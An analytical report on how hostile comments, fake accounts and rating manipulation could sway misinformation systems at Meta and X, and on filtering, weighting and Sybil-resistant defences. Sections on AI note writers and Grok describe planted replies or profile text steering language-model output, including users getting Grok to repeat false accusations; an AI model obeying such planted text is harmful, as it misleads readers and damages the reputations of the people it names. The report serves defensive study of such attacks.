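Meta has repeatedly named comments that express disbelief as a sign of false news. Facebook's *How People Help Fight False News* (2018) explains that a classifier combined such comments with users' reports and the record of the page sharing the post. The classifier estimated how likely a fact-checker was to rate the post false, and Facebook used the estimate to decide whether to send the post to its independent fact-checkers. *Responding to The Guardian* (Carden, 2018), a Facebook reply to press criticism, gave "No way this is real!" as an example of a disbelieving comment.

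| Date | What Meta said | Where it applied | Position now |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Phrases of disbelief feed the classifier | United States | US fact-checking ended in 2025 |
| December 2018 | The number of disbelieving comments is a signal | Fact-checking programme in 24 countries | Ended in the US |
| December 2019 | Disbelieving comments help pick posts for extra reviewers | US pilot | US fact-checking ended in 2025 |
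| April 2025 | Disbelieving comments are a signal | Many countries outside the US | Still on Meta's site in August 2026 |

The latest statement, in Meta's *How fact-checking works*, covers Facebook, Instagram and Threads. It is the best evidence that Meta still uses comments to detect misinformation, but it doesn't include their weight. Facebook said in 2018 that the signals and their weights differed between countries and changed over time.

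These statements suggest that demotion would be easier than promotion. An attacker can add disbelief under a true story but can't delete other people's doubts about a false one. Carden wrote of "the number of comments expressing disbelief". If the classifier uses a count, praise won't lower it. Praise would help a false story only if the classifier used the share of comments expressing disbelief, much as the toy detector uses an average.

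### From a comment to a consequence

Outside the United States, comments expressing disbelief under a true story could raise the classifier's score enough to send the post to fact-checkers. Meta may also show the post lower in people's feeds until someone reviews it. If a fact-checker then rates it false, Meta labels the post, warns people before they share it and greatly reduces its reach. Carden put the average reduction at 80% in 2018. Meta also labels near-identical copies, and pages that repeatedly share false content can lose their advertising income.

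Meta removes misinformation only in limited cases, such as when it could contribute to imminent physical harm or interfere with voting.

The temporary reduction is the weakest point in this process, because it can take effect before anyone has looked at the post. For breaking news, a few hours lower in the feed may do harm that a correct ruling can't later undo. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* describes an August 2024 letter in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company would stop reducing the reach of posts waiting for a fact-checker. Meta's April 2025 page still describes the practice outside the United States, so the change may have been limited to that country.

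Fact-checkers investigate the claim itself, so an accurate story should pass their review no matter how many people have called it fake. They could also choose freely from Facebook's list and rate stories that weren't on it, so keeping a false story off the list didn't guarantee that it would escape review.

Facebook later tried adding another group of people between the classifier and the fact-checkers. *Helping Fact-Checkers Identify False Claims Faster* (Silverman, 2019) describes a US pilot in which contractors looked for other sources that supported or contradicted a suspect post. Fact-checkers could see the results when choosing what to review. The contractors would quickly spot a false alarm about widely reported news, but they might still doubt a true exclusive because no one else had reported it.

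### The cost of false alarms

Fact-checkers can review only a small number of posts. Iyer's *Meta ends fact-checking, but that's not the issue* cites an estimate of 302 fact-checks in January 2020, about ten a day, and argues that the programme was always too small to change online discussion much. An attacker could exploit this limited capacity without changing any final verdicts.

Suppose fact-checkers review ten posts a day, chosen at random from a list of 100 that includes 40 false ones. They catch four false posts a day on average. If hostile comments add 100 true posts to the list, the average falls to two. Real fact-checkers don't choose at random and would skip many obvious false alarms, so the loss would probably be smaller. But skipping a post still takes time.

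The attack might be cheap. If six disbelieving comments from six new accounts were enough to put a post on the list, adding 100 posts would take 600 accounts, which would cost $48 to verify at the Meta average of $0.08 each. Nobody outside Meta knows whether six would be enough. The classifier also uses the page's history, and Facebook said that user feedback alone doesn't trigger a fact-check, because people may report posts they merely dislike.

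### The United States after 2025

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Platformer, citing sources and an internal document, reported that the company had also told its ranking teams to stop penalising misinformation there. Meta's analyses had found that its classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. Ending the penalty stops attackers from triggering it with hostile comments, but it also removes the protection against misinformation.

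Meta replaced the programme with Community Notes, modelled on X's system. The 2026 midterms were the first nationwide US vote since the change, according to Mantzarlis (2026) in *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians — but weren't always fact checks*. TikTok and YouTube have introduced similar systems.

Ratings decide whether a note appears, which makes them a more direct target than comments. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) found, using historical data from X, that attackers could have pushed up to 10.7% of lower-quality notes over the threshold for appearing with fewer than ten ratings per note. X now uses a filter developed in that work. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) found in simulations that the rating algorithm could fail completely when only 5–20% of raters were bad, depending on how polarised the others were.

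Someone promoting a false story on X may not need an attack. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, examined false midterm claims and found that Community Notes had failed to flag 93.1% of them.

### How comments steer X's note writers

Comments still influence which posts get notes on X. Since September 2025, X has allowed AI programs to propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes how X chooses posts for these programs. Users can request a note, and X also counts less direct signals, such as a user posting "@grok is this true?" to Grok, X's built-in chatbot.

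One such signal can put a post in the largest of four feeds for AI writers, which received 24,389 posts a day in June 2026. The smaller feeds require explicit requests, and X considers how useful each user's past requests were. A new account could therefore probably get a post into the largest feed, but would find it harder to get the post into the smaller ones.

X's own program, the Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown on X in that period. Before it drafts a note, a model predicts whether the post will eventually receive one that raters find helpful. The model uses the number of replies, likes and views, the post's age and the author's history. It doesn't use the wording of the replies, so an optimised comment would affect it no more than any other reply.

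Most posts in the largest feed get no note. Of the 682,889 posts there over four weeks, the model passed 116,649. The Community Writer proposed notes for 8,981 of these, and raters approved notes for 946, or about one in 720 posts in the feed. Some of the others may have received notes later, after more requests moved them into a smaller feed.

False alarms could waste volunteers' effort here too, because a note effectively needs ten ratings before it can appear. X also limits how many notes an AI writer can submit each day based on its hit rate, which is the number of helpful notes minus unhelpful ones, as a share of its recent notes. A hit rate of 20% allows 500 notes a day, while 10% allows 50. An attacker who tricked a writer into proposing many unwanted notes could reduce the number it can write about posts that need them.

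The Community Writer is also much easier to study than Meta's classifier. X has published its prompts and the code that trains its prediction model, so an attacker could build a fairly close substitute. Because the program writes so many notes, a single weakness could affect much of the system. The news site Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

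### Which systems read the replies

A system that selects a post because people have questioned it does not necessarily use their comments as evidence about whether the post is true. Only some of X's systems use comments that way.

| System | Does it read replies to the post? | Who approves the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Community Writer | It can, but routine use is undocumented | Volunteer raters |
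| DiResta's note writer | Apparently not | Its owner, then volunteer raters |
| Collaborative Notes | Yes, before drafting | Volunteer raters |
| Grok, answering a user | Probably, at least in some cases | Nobody |

The sample feed in X's guide for AI note writers contains each post's text and identification number but no replies, which a writer has to fetch separately. The Community Writer's language models can search X and fetch posts, and one of them also receives links to X posts that users suggested as sources when they requested a note. Miller and colleagues don't say whether the models routinely read the replies to the post they are judging. The suggested links are a more reliable way than replies for an outsider to get text to the model.

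An independent writer may have less access. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a program that watches for note requests about US elections, looks for evidence and drafts corrections. Reading other posts on X would cost money, and many government websites block the program, so it depends heavily on journalists and fact-checkers. DiResta approves each note before raters see it. Hostile replies are unlikely to influence such a program. Its main difficulty is getting accurate notes published, because raters who disagree politically often don't approve them.

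Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026, are more exposed. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system fetches the post, its comments, any media and existing notes before a language model writes a draft. A hostile comment could therefore influence the draft directly. But only an experienced note writer can start the process, automatic checks reject some drafts, and raters make the final decision. 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people.

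The low success rate limits the damage from a manipulated draft, but it also means an attacker who wants to block a note usually doesn't have to do anything. On 76.5% of the posts with a collaborative note, nobody had proposed any other kind of note. If hostile comments led the model to treat a false post as accurate, there would often be no other note to correct the post.

When a user asks Grok about a post, Grok's answer appears without a vote by raters. An unofficial copy of Grok's tool list, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), includes a tool that fetches a post together with its replies. This is weak evidence, and it doesn't show how often Grok uses the tool or whether the current version still has it.

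### Evidence of manipulation

No published experiment seems to have tested whether planting replies under a post changes Grok's answer or an AI-written note. *The Facade of Truth* (2026), which studies how susceptible language models are to deceptive evidence, comes fairly close. It uses one model to write social media comments hinting that a false claim is true, another to assess their authenticity and a third to make them more credible. But this is a laboratory set-up, and a live thread would also contain genuine replies.

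A mistake Grok made in October 2025 shows how such an attack might work. Thousands of X users asked it about aerial footage on the television channel MSNBC. According to That's Nonsense's *Grok inspired Misinformation reveals a premature dependence on "fact Checking AI"*, Grok wrongly dated the footage to 2017. It cited a proposed Community Note that raters had never approved. Senator Ted Cruz was among those who accused MSNBC of lying, in a post he later deleted. Nobody is known to have planted the note to mislead Grok, but the effect resembled a successful demotion attack because unverified text from a user helped discredit a true report.

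In August 2026, users deliberately got Grok to repeat false accusations about Elon Musk, X's owner, by putting them in their own profiles, according to InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026), which relays a report by Futurism. They used profiles rather than comments, but anyone with an account can write both.

### Laboratory detectors and deployed ones

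Dongwon Lee, who co-wrote the MALCOM paper, told Defense One in 2020 that attacks could fool models "like those Facebook or Twitter may use in-house" (*Meet the AI That's Defeating Automated Fact Checkers*). His team had tested academic detectors, so his claim about the platforms was an inference. That year, Penn State said that detectors on social media relied mainly on headlines and content, and had more recently begun to consider user engagement.

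There are good reasons to doubt that the laboratory success rates apply to Meta. Its classifier can use a page's history and users' reports, which most academic detectors don't have, and these may outweigh anything in the comments. The classifier also predicts what a fact-checker would decide, and a fact-checker then reviews the post. Lee recommended a second or third check for important cases, and Meta's process outside the United States already includes a second check.

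In one respect, though, a deployed system may be easier to manipulate than a laboratory detector, because the attacker may not have to change how a post is classified. At Meta, the attacker may only need to raise a post's score past the level at which the company sends it for review or shows it lower in the feed. That level could be well below the score that indicates the post is probably false.

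Outsiders can't measure how far a few comments would move the score, because Meta publishes neither the scores nor the threshold. They also have had less data on what happens to posts afterwards since August 2024, when Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool that showed which posts were most popular. Outsiders therefore can't confirm that the system is safe, but there is no evidence that hostile comments have caused fact-checkers to label true stories false. That outcome is much less likely than a temporary loss of reach, because it requires human approval.

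Meta could measure its exposure without revealing how the classifier works. It could take posts it has already scored, score them again without comments from new accounts, and count how many would no longer have gone to fact-checkers or lost reach before review. Adding comments and scoring the posts again would show how many comments an attacker needs. Publishing only those totals would let outsiders judge whether the danger is serious while giving attackers little help in writing comments.

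## Filtering out hostile comments

A platform can try to remove hostile comments before its detector reads them. Any filter will miss some hostile comments and remove some genuine ones, and both mistakes help the attacker. When a detector averages comments, its verdict depends on the ratio of hostile to genuine comments that remain. On average, a filter therefore multiplies the number of hostile comments an attacker needs by

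(share of genuine comments kept) / (share of hostile comments kept)

A filter that keeps 90% of genuine comments and 30% of hostile ones triples the number of comments an attacker must post. A filter that keeps equal shares of both doesn't change that number, and one that keeps a larger share of the hostile comments reduces it.

### Spelling and relevance

Le and colleagues tested a filter that uses ScRNN, a neural network that recognises misspelled words, to remove any comment with more than one suspicious word. The filter also compares each comment's topics with the article's, and removes comments that match the article clearly less well than its headline does.

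The filter weakened attacks that tamper with individual words. It cut the success rate by about 66% for HotFlip and about 68% for TextBugger, which misspells or splits an important word so that the detector no longer recognises it ("gave" becomes "ga ve"). Some of this drop was probably unrelated to the tampering, because both methods start from a genuine comment that CopyCat has retrieved, and the spelling check alone removed about a third of those comments in their unaltered form.

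MALCOM's fluent comments did best against the filter on both datasets. The success rate of the version without style training fell much further, from nearly 100% to a figure printed as 0.64%, which may be a misprint for 64%. Style training therefore helps the attacker mainly to get past filters. MALCOM also had an advantage in the relevance check, because Le and colleagues chose among its comments using the same relevance score as the filter. A platform that measures relevance differently might catch more of MALCOM's comments.

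MALCOM's comments passed the spelling check more often than genuine ones did, so using the check alone would make this attack easier. In the toy detector, six hostile comments outweigh eight genuine ones. If the check kept two-thirds of genuine comments and 80% of MALCOM's (the second figure is invented), the attacker would need only five. The check could remove a larger share of genuine comments on a live platform, because Le and colleagues had already removed hashtags, links, mentions of other users and all non-English comments from their data.

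Relevance checks have a similar weakness. Wan and colleagues scored how close comments were in meaning to the post. New comments from a language model averaged 0.528 and reworded ones 0.412, both higher than the originals. A strict relevance filter would therefore remove genuine comments first. It might also remove comments like "No way this is real!", which Meta has used as a sign of false news, because they don't mention any particular article's topic. The filter should work better against the generic comments that Koren and colleagues reused, which had little to do with even their original articles.

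A filter could instead look for comments that are unusual in meaning. Tong and colleagues measured how far their hostile comments were from the centre of the genuine ones. On average, the hostile comments were only 0.25 to 0.35 standard deviations further out than a typical genuine comment. If the distances follow a bell curve, a cut-off that removed 5% of genuine comments would catch no more than about 10% of hostile ones.

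### Repeated comments

Duplicate detection works well against the crudest attack. In the toy example, an attacker who posts the same comment six times lowers the probability of "false" from 73% to 47%. If the platform keeps only one copy, the probability is 67%. Searching for repeated phrases could also expose UniTrigger, which puts the same few words at the start of many comments.

But honest readers repeat one another too. Many people may write "fake news" under the same story or post the same link to a fact-check, and the filter would count their comments as one. A platform could reduce this problem by matching only longer comments.

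Rewording a comment gets it past a filter that looks for exact matches. Wan and colleagues had Mistral-7B rephrase a comment in three ways with a single instruction. The platform could look for comments with the same meaning instead, but then eight readers who independently noticed the same error in a story would look like a campaign.

### Detecting machine-written text

Le and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell MALCOM's comments from genuine ones. It used 91 features of word choice and was 68% accurate. They estimate that it would remove about 70% of generated comments and 30% of human ones. This assumes that it misses generated comments about as often as it wrongly removes human ones. A classifier that removed 90% of generated comments and 54% of human ones would also be 68% accurate on a set with equal numbers of each.

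With the 70% and 30% figures, the multiplier is 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. In the toy example, the filter leaves 5.6 of the eight genuine comments on average. More than 3.5 hostile comments must survive to change the verdict, so the attacker has to post 12 instead of six. If the filter removed no genuine comments, the attacker would need 17.

Twelve comments are enough only on average, because which ones survive the filter depends partly on chance. If the filter judges each comment independently, an attack with twelve comments would work about half the time, and one with twenty would work about 86% of the time. At an average price of ten cents per verified X account, twenty single-use accounts cost $2.

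The filter's errors matter even more when attacks are rare. If 100 of 10,000 comments are hostile, the filter removes 70 of them along with 2,970 genuine comments, so only about 2% of the comments it removes are hostile.

Koren and colleagues are far more optimistic, stating that synthetic comments "can be identified with 99% accuracy". Their two-page abstract describes no test and cites no source for this figure. It is still plausible under favourable conditions and doesn't contradict the 68%, because accuracy depends on the classifier and on whether it was trained on text from the generator that produced the comments.

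Wan and colleagues' results show how much it matters to train a detector on manipulated comments. They trained DeBERTa this way and also tested Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, which need no such training because they measure how predictable a text is to a language model. They compared the detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random machine-written comment a higher score than a random human one, so guessing scores 50%. Fast-DetectGPT averaged 74% and Binoculars 80%, while DeBERTa scored over 99%.

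DeBERTa's advantage shrank when the comments differed from those it was trained on. After training on newly generated comments, it averaged only 68% on reworded ones. Mistral-7B wrote both kinds, so switching its task from generating comments to rewording them was enough to cause most of the loss.

Attackers can also change the model itself. For tests on short posts in the style of X, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on up to 2,000 real tweets. Fine-tuning each model in their study took ten minutes to three hours and cost at most $26. The table shows how often each detector correctly identified whether a person or a model wrote a post. RoBERTa is a language model that the researchers trained as a classifier, and GPTZero is a commercial tool.

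| Detector | Ordinary GPT-4o | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, trained on posts from the model being tested | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| RoBERTa, trained on posts from GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 50.3% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |

A filter trained on comments from one ordinary model can therefore work well on comments from another, but an attacker who fine-tunes a model in private can make the filter no better than guessing. Dawkins and colleagues gave RoBERTa examples from the fine-tuned model, which a platform would rarely have, but it still did little better than Le and colleagues' classifier.

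Other work also finds that detectors can still recognise machine-written replies when they have suitable examples. *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) compared replies by nine open models with real ones from X, Bluesky and Reddit. Its classifier was at least 85% accurate at first, and 70–80% accurate after the researchers adjusted the models' output to look more human. Machine-written replies were hardest to detect on X. A larger model was no better at passing as human, so attackers may gain less from more capable models than from models trained on the right kind of text. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (2026) also found that fine-tuned models came closest to human writing, while replies from models that were only prompted were easier to detect.

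Among other adjustments, Pagan and colleagues tried generating 20 replies and keeping the one that a classifier scored as most human-like. An attacker could do the same. But the replies chosen this way were less similar in meaning to what the real user had written, so the comment most likely to pass a filter may not be the most useful to the attacker.

Comments are also short. Le and colleagues used comments five to 20 words long, and Wan and colleagues asked for no more than 30 words. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) found that detectors did worse as texts got shorter and were of very limited use on the shortest ones. RoBERTa was the best detector for texts under 50 words. The near-perfect scores on familiar models show that a classifier can still work on comments this short, but ready-made tools have little text to analyze.

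### Comments that people really wrote

A machine-text detector estimates whether a person or a machine wrote a comment, so reused human comments escape it altogether. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* describes these comments as "indistinguishable from the rest".

A copied human comment doesn't read as machine-written, but it still matches its original. A platform that keeps old comments could search for the match, although short remarks would match many others by chance. The attacker could avoid a match by having a language model reword the comment, but the comment would then be machine-written. Wan and colleagues tested two ready-made detection tools on simple rewordings. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUC of 70% and Binoculars 84%, so a platform would still miss many reworded comments.

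*Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* suggests filtering comments by the properties that make them effective in an attack. One such property is influence on the detector's verdict. Removing the most influential comments would catch many carefully chosen hostile ones, but it could also remove the best genuine evidence, such as the reader's point that a president can't grant citizenship.

### Human review

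People could check comments instead. Le and colleagues recruited over 100 workers online and asked them to recognise MALCOM's comments on PHEME posts.

| Task | Responses | Correct | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a machine-written comment | 46 | 61% | 0.07 |
| Recognise a human-written comment | 56 | 58% | 0.11 |
| Pick the machine-written comment from a pair | 120 | 54% | 0.18 |

The p-value is the probability of a result at least this good if everyone were guessing. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, and none of these p-values is. Le and colleagues conclude that the comments are very hard to tell apart.

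The study was too small to show that people can't do it. With 46 responses, a score of 61% is compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to 75%. If the true rate were 61%, a study of this size would fail to find a significant result more than half the time. A study would need roughly 130 responses to have an 80% chance of finding one.

Larger studies found that people do slightly better than chance. Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025), in *The Collective Turing Test*, showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one generated, and collected 1,205 judgements. They identified the real discussion 61% of the time overall, 66% when GPT-4o had generated the other one and 56% when Llama 3 had. Dawkins and colleagues collected about 3,400 judgements on posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o, and people scored 53.9%. This is almost the same as MALCOM's result for pairs, but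 with this many judgements it is clearly above chance.

People filter out hostile comments better than chance, but not well. Reviewers who did as well as those in the MALCOM study would keep 58% of genuine comments and 39% of hostile ones, which would raise the number of hostile comments needed in the toy example from six to eight. Reviewing is also slow. Le and colleagues discarded any response that took less than 30 seconds. The misleading posts on X that Zhang and colleagues studied had about 1,200 comments each, so at 30 seconds per comment a reviewer would need ten hours for one post.

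Reviewers may do better if they look for something other than machine authorship, such as false claims, though checking claims would take even longer. Judging whether a comment is relevant and sounds natural would not be enough, because the annotators who applied those tests to Tong and colleagues' hostile comments accepted most of them.

### Whose comments disappear

Filters remove some kinds of genuine comments more often than others. Spelling checks count against people who write informally, in dialect or in a second language, and machine-text detectors can count against polished writing. When Bouleimen and colleagues asked their most successful participants how they had recognised generated discussions, the participants mentioned formal wording, politeness and a lack of sarcasm or humour.

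The spelling check may remove comments by people writing in a second language, and if they use a language model to correct their mistakes, the machine-text detector may remove the comments instead. Dawkins and colleagues point out that language models help people who aren't fluent to write clearly, and that detectors may wrongly flag some demographic groups more often than others. They recommend treating machine authorship as only one piece of evidence.

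These losses can also make the detector less accurate. Suppose a false story concerns an immigrant neighbourhood, and three of the eight genuine comments in the toy example come from residents who know it is false. The residents' comments score +0.8 each and the other five score zero, so the mean is still 0.3. If the filter removes the residents' comments because of their English, the probability of "false" falls from 73% to 60% before any attack. Two hostile comments that pass the filter are then enough to change the verdict, instead of six.

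A platform can reduce the harm to commenters by hiding suspicious comments from the detector while leaving them visible to readers. The residents could then still warn their neighbours. But they probably wouldn't know that the platform had hidden their comments from the detector, so they would have no reason to appeal.

### Ignoring all comments

The simplest filter removes all comments from the detector's input. It stops every comment attack on the verdict, needs no updating and treats all commenters alike, but the detector loses whatever accuracy the comments would have added.

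In Wan and colleagues' tests, ignoring comments led to little loss of accuracy. BERT without comments was more accurate than dEFEND with them on all seven misinformation datasets, by an average of 5.5 percentage points. If a developer had picked the most accurate detector for each dataset, considering only detectors that ignored comments would have lowered accuracy by an average of about 1.1 points. However, these posts had at most ten comments each, and the loss could be larger for detectors that use long discussions.

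If a detector was trained with comments, filtering out many of them can reduce its accuracy more than training it without comments would have. When Wan and colleagues deleted half the comments at random, BERT's accuracy fell by 2.9% and DeBERTa's by 3.1%. Versions trained without comments were less than 1% worse than those trained with them. A platform that filters heavily should therefore retrain its detector on filtered discussions. Le and colleagues measured how many attacks and comments got past their filter, but not how it affected accuracy on posts that hadn't been attacked.

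Even if average accuracy falls only slightly, the detector can still misjudge important posts, such as false stories that only a knowledgeable reader would recognise. Publishers can also still mislead a content-only detector by editing their own text, as Zhou and colleagues did with Fakebox. But outsiders can't edit an honest publisher's text, and they could no longer get its true story flagged as false by commenting on it.

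## Weighting comments by who posts them

A platform doesn't have to choose between believing every comment and ignoring them all. Under source weighting, a comment counts for more or less according to the account that posted it. In a detector that averages comments, the average becomes

weighted mean = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where s is a comment's score and w is the weight of the account behind it. Text filters fail against fluent or copied comments, but good writing doesn't make a new account any older.

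### What a weight can depend on

Each basis for a weight rests on an assumption about what attackers can't easily fake, and each penalises some genuine users.

| Basis | How an attacker gets around it | Genuine users who lose weight |
|---|---|---|
| Account age | Buys or hijacks old accounts | New users |
| Verified identity | Pays people to use theirs | People without documents, or who need anonymity |
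| Past accuracy | Comments honestly at first | People who rarely comment |
| Network position | Wins followers among real users | People with few connections |
| Signs of coordination | Varies timing and wording | Friends and organised volunteers |

A hijacked account is especially useful to an attacker because it comes with its owner's age, contacts, record and perhaps verified identity.

Researchers have long used several of these signals to find bots. Ferrara (2023), in *Social bot detection in the age of ChatGPT*, lists short account lifespans, high posting rates, lopsided follower counts and tightly connected groups. Simple rules based on these signals can miss bots that imitate people and flag people who behave like bots. Giving a wrongly flagged user's comments less weight does less harm than banning the user, because the detector still takes those comments into account.

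### The toy detector with weights

Suppose the toy detector gives established accounts a weight of 1 and throwaway accounts a weight of 0.2. Eight genuine comments from established accounts, each scoring +0.3, have a total weight of 8. The verdict changes once the hostile weight exceeds 0.625 times that, or 5. Twenty-five throwaway comments bring the total score to zero, and a 26th changes the verdict. Without weighting, six comments would be enough.

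An attacker can still afford this. At about ten cents per verified account on X, 26 single-use accounts cost $2.60 instead of 60 cents. Capping the combined weight of all throwaway accounts is more effective. With a cap of 4, a thousand hostile comments have no more effect than 20. The weighted mean stops at −0.13 and the probability of "false" at 53%, so no number of throwaway accounts can change the verdict.

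The cap works only if there are enough genuine comments to outweigh it. If a post has six genuine comments, the attacker needs a weight of just over 3.75, which the cap allows, so 19 hostile comments are enough. Lowering the weight doesn't help when a post has no genuine comments, because the formula divides by the total weight. A single hostile comment then supplies the whole signal whether it weighs 1 or 0.2, and the probability still falls to 17%.

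A designer can fix this by adding a constant to the total weight, as if every post began with some neutral comments. With a constant of 5, changing the verdict on a post with no other comments takes seven comments from throwaway accounts instead of one. But genuine comments also count for less, so the eight in the example now give 68% instead of 73%.

A larger problem is that the detector can't tell a genuine newcomer from a throwaway account. The next table leaves out the constant and shows how many hostile comments the attacker needs when some genuine commenters are new or when the attacker uses better accounts.

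| Genuine commenters | Hostile accounts | Comments needed | With the cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 established | Throwaway | 26 | No number is enough |
| 4 established, 4 new | Throwaway | 16 | 16 |
| 8 new | Throwaway | 6 | 6 |
| 8 established | Aged, hijacked or paid | 6 | 6 |

If all the genuine commenters are new, their weights shrink along with the attacker's and the protection disappears. This could happen on a young platform, or when a local disaster brings in residents who have never posted before.

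New users may also be the people who know most about a story. In the earlier example of a false story about an immigrant neighbourhood, three residents scored +0.8 each and five other readers scored zero. If the residents have new accounts, the weighting lowers the probability of "false" from 73% to 64% before any attack, and 11 comments from throwaway accounts can change the verdict.

Attackers can get around both the weights and the cap by using old accounts. Most accounts in the fox8 botnet were over seven years old, so a rule based on age would have given them full weight. Without a cap, an attacker does better with an established account whenever it costs less than five times as much as a throwaway one.

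### One party posing as many

The classic analysis of false identities comes from computer networks. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, considered in 2002 a network whose members know one another only through messages. A Sybil attack is one in which a single member poses as many. Without a central authority to vouch for identities, a member can test newcomers directly, by setting each a task that uses up computing power, storage or bandwidth, or can accept newcomers that others vouch for. Douceur proved four limits on these methods:

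1. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass for at least ten members.
2. If the tests don't all happen at the same time, one attacker can pass for any number, by reusing the same resources for each.
3. If a newcomer needs a certain number of vouchers, a group of attackers of that size can vouch for unlimited false identities.
4. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can present a different identity to each group of them and collect enough vouchers for several.

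Douceur's model assumes that every message arrives and that nobody can jam the network. These assumptions help the defender, which makes the negative results stronger. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, false identities are always possible, except under conditions that no large network could meet.

A social media company is a central authority, so the theorem doesn't rule out a defence. But the company usually knows its users only through what they send it, and many of its checks have the same weaknesses. A puzzle at sign-up tests accounts one at a time, so an attacker can create many accounts by solving the puzzles in turn. An invitation scheme that requires three existing members fails once an attacker has three accounts, because those accounts can invite more.

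Phone checks rely on the authority of telephone companies. Douceur warns that when designers rely on someone else's system in this way, an apparently unrelated change to that system can undermine their own system's security. Cheap virtual numbers and banks of SIM cards have weakened phone verification in a similar way.

### Trust that spreads through a network

A platform could instead compute trust from the links between accounts, for example by giving weight to accounts that trusted accounts follow. Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that a large class of such rules can't resist false identities. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes that result and extends the theory.

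Symmetric rules score accounts using only the pattern of links between them, so two accounts that swap places in the pattern also swap scores. An attacker could in principle build a replica of the whole network out of fake accounts. Because the replica has the same pattern of links as the original, a symmetric rule would give the fake copy of the most trusted account the same score as the real one.

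According to *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016), the impossibility holds even if the attacker can add only one extra account. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages by their links, is symmetric and therefore vulnerable.

The theorem doesn't apply to asymmetric rules, which treat some accounts as special. A platform might start from a few thousand accounts it already trusts and measure how strongly others connect to them. Fake accounts can link to one another freely, but they gain no trust until real users link to them. However, somebody has to choose the starting accounts, and honest people far from them in the network score poorly.

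Even this may not be enough for a comment-aware detector. Cheng and Friedman's conditions concern how highly any one false identity can score, but Stannat and colleagues point out that many identities with modest scores can still bring a large combined benefit. They therefore compare the attacker's total gain with their total honest contribution, and require the ratio to stay finite however many identities there are. This suits a detector better, because the detector adds up the weights of all the accounts under a post. A finite ratio could still be large, though, and a comment attack may need only a small advantage on one story.

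### Making accounts earn their influence

Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* describes an influence limiter, first published in 2007, that doesn't require the system to identify anyone. The limiter gives each account a small amount of influence and lets the account earn more by being useful.

The limiter was designed for recommendations, such as which films a person will like. Each time someone rates an item, the system records how far the rating moved its prediction. Once the right answer is known, it calculates whether that move reduced or increased the error. It then limits the account's next rating so that

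largest possible harm ≤ total help so far + c/n

where n is the number of false identities the system must withstand and c is the total damage its designers will accept. Each account can therefore do at most c/n more harm than good, and n accounts can do at most c. With c = 1 and n = 1,000, a new account starts with an allowance of 0.001.

The guarantee holds regardless of how many users are honest. It also gives raters who want influence a reason to rate honestly, because they earn influence by rating accurately.

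The drawback is that the system largely ignores honest newcomers' early ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to log(n/c), where n is the number of false identities the system prepares for. With c = 1, preparing for a million false identities instead of a thousand roughly doubles this bound.

They also proved that no other design can avoid a loss of this order. An informed newcomer looks much like one who guesses at random until both have rated many items, so a system that limits the guesser's influence must also limit the informed rater's. If an attacker can create unlimited false identities, a robust system has to discard everything genuine raters contribute.

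If the method were applied to comments, fact-checkers would need to supply the right answers. They review few posts, so most commenters would never build a record. The limiter also measures harm by the size of the error, not by the importance of the story. An attacker could gain influence on a hundred trivial posts and use it on a false report of a bank failure. This could have serious consequences while staying within the mathematical bound. And the bound covers only the immediate effect of a rating, not its influence on later raters.

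Users' ability to open new accounts limits how far any system can punish bad behaviour. Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2007), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, use the term whitewashing for a user with a poor reputation starting afresh under a new name. If the toy detector lowered a dishonest account's weight to 0.05, its owner could open a new one and return to 0.2. An attacker therefore never has to accept a weight lower than a newcomer's, unless opening an account takes money or effort.

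### Flags from people with a record

Flags are simpler evidence than comments. A user who flags a story is reporting that it is false, and a platform can compare that report with a fact-checker's verdict. To score commenters the same way, the platform must first work out what each comment claims, and jokes, questions and partial corrections have no obvious score. Comments are also public, so one reader may repeat another's mistake.

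Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, developed an algorithm called Detective that learns how reliable each user's flags are. For every user, it estimates the probability of flagging a false story and the probability of flagging a true one. It then combines the evidence with Bayes' rule. For a single flag,

new odds of "false" = old odds × P(flag if false) / P(flag if true)

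The next table applies this rule to the types of user in their simulation, starting from a 20% probability that the story is false.

| Who flags the story | P(flag if false) | P(flag if true) | Probability of "false" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good user | 0.9 | 0.1 | 69% |
| Indifferent user | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
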